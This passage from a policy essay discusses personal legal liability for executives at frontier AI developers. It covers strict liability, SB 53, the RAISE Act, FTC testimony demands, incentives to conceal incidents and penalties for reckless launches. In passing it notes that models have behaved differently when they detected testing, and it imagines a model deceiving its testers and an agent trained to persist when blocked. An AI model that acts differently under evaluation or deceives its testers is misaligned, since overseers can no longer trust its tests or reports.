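In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, proposes strict liability for companies that build AI systems combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Less dangerous systems would qualify for safe harbors, where the ordinary rules would apply.

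The gross negligence threshold would protect an executive who made an honest mistake. Delaware lets companies waive their directors' liability for gross negligence, so Aguirre's rule would change a lot if outsiders could use it. But a developer could defeat the rule by paying the damages itself. The law would need to forbid indemnification and insurance for these penalties, as British bank regulators and the American clawback rule already do.

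The laws that American states have actually passed stop at the company.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum civil penalty | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Large frontier developer |

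At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Neither law requires a named executive to certify the company's safety or to pay the penalty if the company breaks its promises. Publicity may matter more than the penalty. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone slightly further by requiring developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Its author removed the criminal penalty in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

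Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 shows that a technology law can hold individuals accountable. If an online platform fails to give the regulator information it demands, a manager the platform has named as responsible can face prosecution for not taking reasonable steps to prevent the failure. Because the offense concerns withholding information, it is easier to prove than one based on causing harm.

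On October 26, 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify in an investigation of harm to consumers, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). People at other AI companies had also received such demands. Earlier that month, the agency had sent Anthropic and OpenAI 50 pages of demands each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy.

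Executives who lie under oath can be prosecuted, and their testimony can establish who knew about a danger and when, which many personal liability rules require. A demand for testimony isn't itself a penalty, though, and the agency hasn't accused these executives of anything. Its power covers unfair or deceptive practices, so it can act if a company misleads customers about its safeguards, but it would find it harder to act against a developer that truthfully described a reckless plan.

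The agency has also written orders that continue to bind individuals after they change companies. After a data breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, it named the chief executive in its 2023 order. If he runs another company that collects personal data from more than 25,000 people, he must set up a security program there too. A similar order could require an AI executive to test models properly at their next company. It would burden them much less than a ban, but they couldn't escape it by resigning.

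### Shared decisions, expert advice and lucky escapes

In the hospital accident, one team might have trained the model to persist when blocked. Another might have chosen the tests, while a manager set the release date and a salesperson promised the hospitals that the agent could work alone. Perhaps none of them did anything terrible. Gadinis reports that Anthropic also warns it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code, so a person may not have made every part of the decision.

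Investigators who look for the guilty person only after the harm will often find nobody. The British regime avoids this problem by naming someone in advance, and Park's case shows that a court can hold a company president responsible for a warehouse he didn't run. At a frontier developer, the named person needs the power to stop a release and enough staff to check it. A safety chief who can only advise should not carry the blame for a launch that the chief executive ordered.

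Personal accountability is harder to justify when an executive relied on expert advice. Delaware fully protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care, and it would be absurd to require a chief executive to redo an alignment team's work. But Park relied on his staff after the same arrangement had already failed in Philadelphia, and Abarca didn't check what his supplier told him. Reliance was a poor excuse in both cases because they had reasons to doubt what they heard.

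AI experts disagree so much that an executive can often get the answer they want by choosing whom to ask. If five outside evaluators each have an independent one-in-five chance of missing a danger, there is a 67% chance that at least one will approve the model. An executive who hired all five and showed the board only the approval could truthfully say that an expert had cleared it. To prevent this, the law could have someone else choose the evaluator and require the executive to disclose every assessment. An executive who followed these rules and the evaluator's advice but turned out to be wrong should probably face no personal penalty, even after a disaster. The company and its insurers should compensate the victims.

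Suppose an executive skips a test required by the company's safety framework, and the model turns out to be harmless. Under Taleb and Sandis's view of moral luck, this executive is as guilty as one whose model killed people. The existing tools treat the lucky executive very differently.

| Tool | Can it punish a risk that did no harm? |
| --- | --- |
| Duty of oversight | Hardly ever, because the company has lost nothing to sue for |
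| Responsible officer doctrine | Yes, if taking the risk is itself an offense |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certification | Yes, if the executive knowingly signed a false report |
| Senior Managers Regime | Yes, if the company broke a rule |
| Clawback under American listing rules | Only after an accounting correction |
| Deferred pay or inside debt | Usually not, unless the contract says so |

Prosecutors didn't have to show that anyone had fallen ill from food in Park's warehouse. Storing food among rats was enough.

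### Concealment, scapegoats and the wrong people staying

An executive who might go to prison over an incident has a strong reason to hide it. Gadinis lists scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022 in which insiders knew long before outsiders did, and thinks the danger of concealment is greater at a frontier lab. Anthropic's monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models, and its models have behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested. An executive would sometimes be the only person able to tell the public that something had gone wrong.

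If money were all that mattered, the executive would report an incident when

penalty after reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for hiding it

If outsiders would discover one hidden incident in five, and the penalty for a discovered one is $50 million, reporting is cheaper on average only if the penalty for a reported incident is below $10 million. Heavy penalties for reported incidents are therefore counterproductive unless discovery is likely. American aviation has used this idea since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run program can usually avoid a penalty for it, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. Under the same rule for AI, executives would face a light penalty if they disclosed a near miss and a heavy one if they hid it. Protecting whistleblowers would help by making discovery more likely.

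A company can also satisfy the public by blaming a junior employee. American prosecutors charged only one person over the 737 MAX crashes, Mark Forkner, who was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the plane. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, left with about $62 million and later paid $1 million to settle charges that he had misled investors about the plane's safety. Naming the responsible executives in advance makes it harder to shift blame this way, but a company could still name someone expendable, so the list should begin with the chief executive.

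Penalties may drive away the people the public would most want in charge. Suppose an executive would owe $1 billion after a disaster. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% faces an expected cost of $100 million and may decline the job, while someone who puts it at 0.01% expects a cost of only $100,000 and takes it. Overconfident people already have an advantage in reaching the top of AI companies, and this penalty would increase it.

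The penalty has that effect because it depends on the outcome. If the law instead punishes specific failures, such as skipping a test or lying to an evaluator, a careful executive can avoid punishment no matter how dangerous they think AI is. Some would still leave for fear of an unfair prosecution, so the duties have to be clear enough that an honest executive can tell whether they have met them.

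Governments can misuse personal penalties too. According to Curi, Anthropic told investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny. It had clashed with the federal government because it refused to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The investigation may be justified, but an official who can threaten an executive with prison has more influence over a developer than one who can only fine it, and could use that influence for purposes unrelated to safety. Clear duties and independent courts reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

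A single person also has too little to lose. A founder's $20 billion fortune would cover only 1% of the losses from a $2 trillion disaster, and a life sentence can't be made longer if a million more people die. If the penalty had to match the harm, personal accountability would fail for the largest disasters, where it matters most.

To deter someone, though, a penalty only has to outweigh what that person gains. Suppose again that halving a 1% chance of disaster costs a developer $15 billion, including profit lost to a rival. The owners together gain $8.75 billion from the lower risk of losing the company. A founder with 1.4% of the shares bears $210 million of the cost and gets about $120 million of the benefit, so skipping the precaution earns the founder roughly $90 million. If the authorities catch half of such decisions, a penalty of just over $180 million is enough. The founder can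 pay that with less than 1% of their shares. The penalty needed is the same whether the disaster would cost $2 trillion or $16 trillion.

Personal penalties work only if the law can specify which precaution a founder should have taken. Weil prefers strict liability because regulators often don't know which precautions to require. Personal penalties are best for enforcing precautions that experts already understand, such as protecting a model from theft, and can't make anyone discover new ones.

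### Penalties before any harm

No court would be left to punish anyone after human extinction, and penalties for near misses help only if a near miss happens first. A law against risking everyone's lives therefore has to penalize taking the risk, whether or not harm results, as speeding fines do.

The offense could be training a model past a certain level of ability without adequate security, releasing it before an independent evaluation, or hiding a result that suggested it was deceiving its testers. The executive would break the law as soon as they made the decision. A court wouldn't have to estimate the probability of extinction, as juries would under Weil's proposal, but the legislature would have to decide which risks are unacceptable and choose tests that detect them. An executive could still release a model that passed every test and proved disastrous. If the law permitted a small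 risk with each release, it would also need to limit the total risk.

Such penalties can also take away the reward for winning the gamble, though money may not be what executives care about most. Someone who wants to be remembered for building the first superintelligence might fear a lifetime ban from the industry more than a fine of several billion dollars.

The government would have to be willing to punish an executive whose reckless launch had gone well, perhaps while the new system was curing diseases. Voters might see the executive as a hero and demand a pardon. An executive who expected this would take the threat less seriously. A company in control of a superintelligence might also be too powerful for any court to punish. The penalty is more credible if it applies to an earlier step, such as starting a training run without approval, when the executive has nothing to show the public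 and the authorities can still stop the work.
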